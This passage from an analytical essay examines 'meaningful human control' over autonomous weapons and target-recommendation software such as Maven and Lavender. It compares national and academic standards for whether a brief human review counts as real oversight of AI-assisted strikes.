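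Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) call the "wider loop" approach, which locates control in a commander's planning, too permissive. Bode and Watts similarly hold that control at the moment of use is decisive, even if design and planning matter too. Amoroso and Tamburrini also criticise the search for a single formula, because one that suits a missile-defence gun will be too lax or too strict for other weapons.

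A reasonable compromise would let armed forces divide the work but require them to name, for each attack, at least one person who knew enough about the target to judge it and could still have stopped the strike. The F-16 mission would probably meet this requirement if the commander who approved the compound could recall the aircraft, but the Patriot engagement would not. Using a missile-defence gun over empty sea would also break the rule if nobody had time to look at the incoming object, so the rule would need an exception for targets that can only be munitions.

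### Twenty seconds per target

In recent wars, much of the controversy has been about software that recommends targets. Such decision-support systems are not autonomous weapons, because a person decides whether to attack and then uses a separate weapon to do it. The American armed forces use one called the Maven Smart System. According to *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper from the European think tank cep, it helps operators identify and strike targets and passes its recommendations through the chain of command for approval. A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover Maven.

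The best-known case comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing interviews with six intelligence officers, reported that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants for attack. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. The officers believed the system was wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous and the army's procedures are not public, so outsiders cannot establish how typical the 20-second check was.

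The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* raises the same problem in Ukraine. It discusses what happens when armed forces keep a human in the loop in name, but there are more targets than any operator can review and engagements move faster than people can react. In an interview published by the European Research Council, Bode said that "we comfort ourselves" with the human in the loop, although that person may lack the necessary awareness of the situation.

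An example with invented figures shows why a commander might still prefer the short review. Suppose software recommends 200 targets, of which 20 are wrong. An analyst who spends 30 minutes on each needs 100 hours and finds half of the mistakes, so 10 wrong targets get through. An analyst who spends 20 seconds on each needs 67 minutes and finds one mistake in ten, so 18 get through. The short review saves a commander in a hurry almost 99 hours but leads to eight more wrongful attacks. In both cases, the official record would show a human approval for every strike.

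Whether 20 seconds is enough depends on which version of the standard one applies. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists several official formulas. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. British defence policy refers to meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement", so the British government uses the campaigners' phrase at home but explains it with the weaker term it prefers in Geneva. The table applies these and other standards to an analyst who approves a recommended target after 20 seconds and has no other information about it.

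| Standard | Satisfied? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Affirmative human decision", as in the US law of 1987 | Yes | A person said yes |
| British "context-appropriate human involvement" | Probably | A person was involved, and the context was urgent |
| NATO's judgement, care and responsibility | Arguably | The analyst can be held responsible, but 20 seconds allow little care |
| Article 36's conditions of 2013 | No | There was a positive action, but not enough information about the target |
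| Ekelhof's distributed control | Depends | Somebody else may have examined this target earlier |
| Bode and Watts's conditions | No | The analyst could not question the recommendation |

Bode and Watts say operators must understand the situation and how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses. Operators must also be able to scrutinise the system's choice, for example by comparing it with intelligence from another source, and to abort the attack. According to +972, the Lavender officer knew the system's main weakness and could refuse a target, but had almost no way to check an individual recommendation.

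Time is therefore only part of the problem. The analyst could spend an hour looking at the same screen and learn nothing new, whereas a missile crew may need only a few seconds to recognise a rocket. Holland Michel warns that a user may have all the means of control, such as a kill switch, without any duty to use them. One remedy he mentions is "cognitive forcing", an interface design that makes the user think before deciding. A display might block approval until the analyst had checked another source for civilians near the target. Because this would slow the analyst down, a commander who wants 200 targets by the evening might switch it off.

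### Does talk of human control make the weapons acceptable?

The term's vagueness may help to justify these practices as well as failing to restrain them. In 2018 Israel told the expert group that "humans are always those who decide", since people decide to use any weapon, autonomous or not. If that is enough, every autonomous weapon is already under human control and no rule is needed. Britain argued in the same year that combining people and machines would make decisions faster and more accurate and might increase confidence that armed forces obey the law. Statements like these present the human role as a reassurance without specifying what the human can do. Bode and Watts quote a harsher description of the operator as "ethical cover" for an almost entirely mechanical act.

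The debate's focus on the moment when a weapon selects and attacks a target also draws attention away from the software that compiled the list of targets. An army can truthfully say that a person approved every strike, and the phrase "human control" makes this seem to explain how the names got on the list.

The warning is serious, but it applies only partly to "meaningful human control". The governments that rely most on the reassurance that people always decide have generally avoided "meaningful" in Geneva, preferring words such as "judgment", "involvement" or "supervision". They could still offer that reassurance if campaigners stopped using their phrase. The word "meaningful" invites the objection that a person's approval was worthless.

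Supporters of the term can reply that without it, critics would have no standard to cite. Bode (2025) writes that the need for a sufficient level of human control has become a recognised principle across various international initiatives. She and Watts use the term as a standard in their study, since their charge that control has become "meaningless" presupposes that it should mean something. The term also has supporters in the American armed forces. In *The End of the Loop*, Major Jason DiNapoli (2026) argues for meaningful human control of artificial intelligence by the Department of Defense, whose directive avoids the term.

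This reply claims too much. The Pentagon investigated the Iran Air disaster in 1988, and Britain published its findings on the Tornado in 2004, years before Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control". Investigators didn't need the phrase to ask what the crew knew, how they had trained and how the equipment worked. After an accident, they can cite more precise standards than meaningful human control.

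The phrase is more useful when there has been no accident. A crew that approves 200 correct strikes without being able to assess any of them may have followed every instruction, and there will be no inquiry. A critic can still object that the crew had no meaningful control and will not catch the next mistake. The government can answer with a weaker reading of the term, so the critic may not win the argument, but officials at least have to explain what the crew was there to do.

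Bode and Watts want states to write their conditions into a treaty. This would make such arguments easier to settle, because they would depend on facts, such as whether an operator knew of a classification problem or had a second source of information. But those facts are hard to get. We know that the Patriot crew had about a minute because Britain published a summary of the inquiry after an ally shot down one of its jets and killed the crew. Armed forces seldom release such details about strikes on their enemies.
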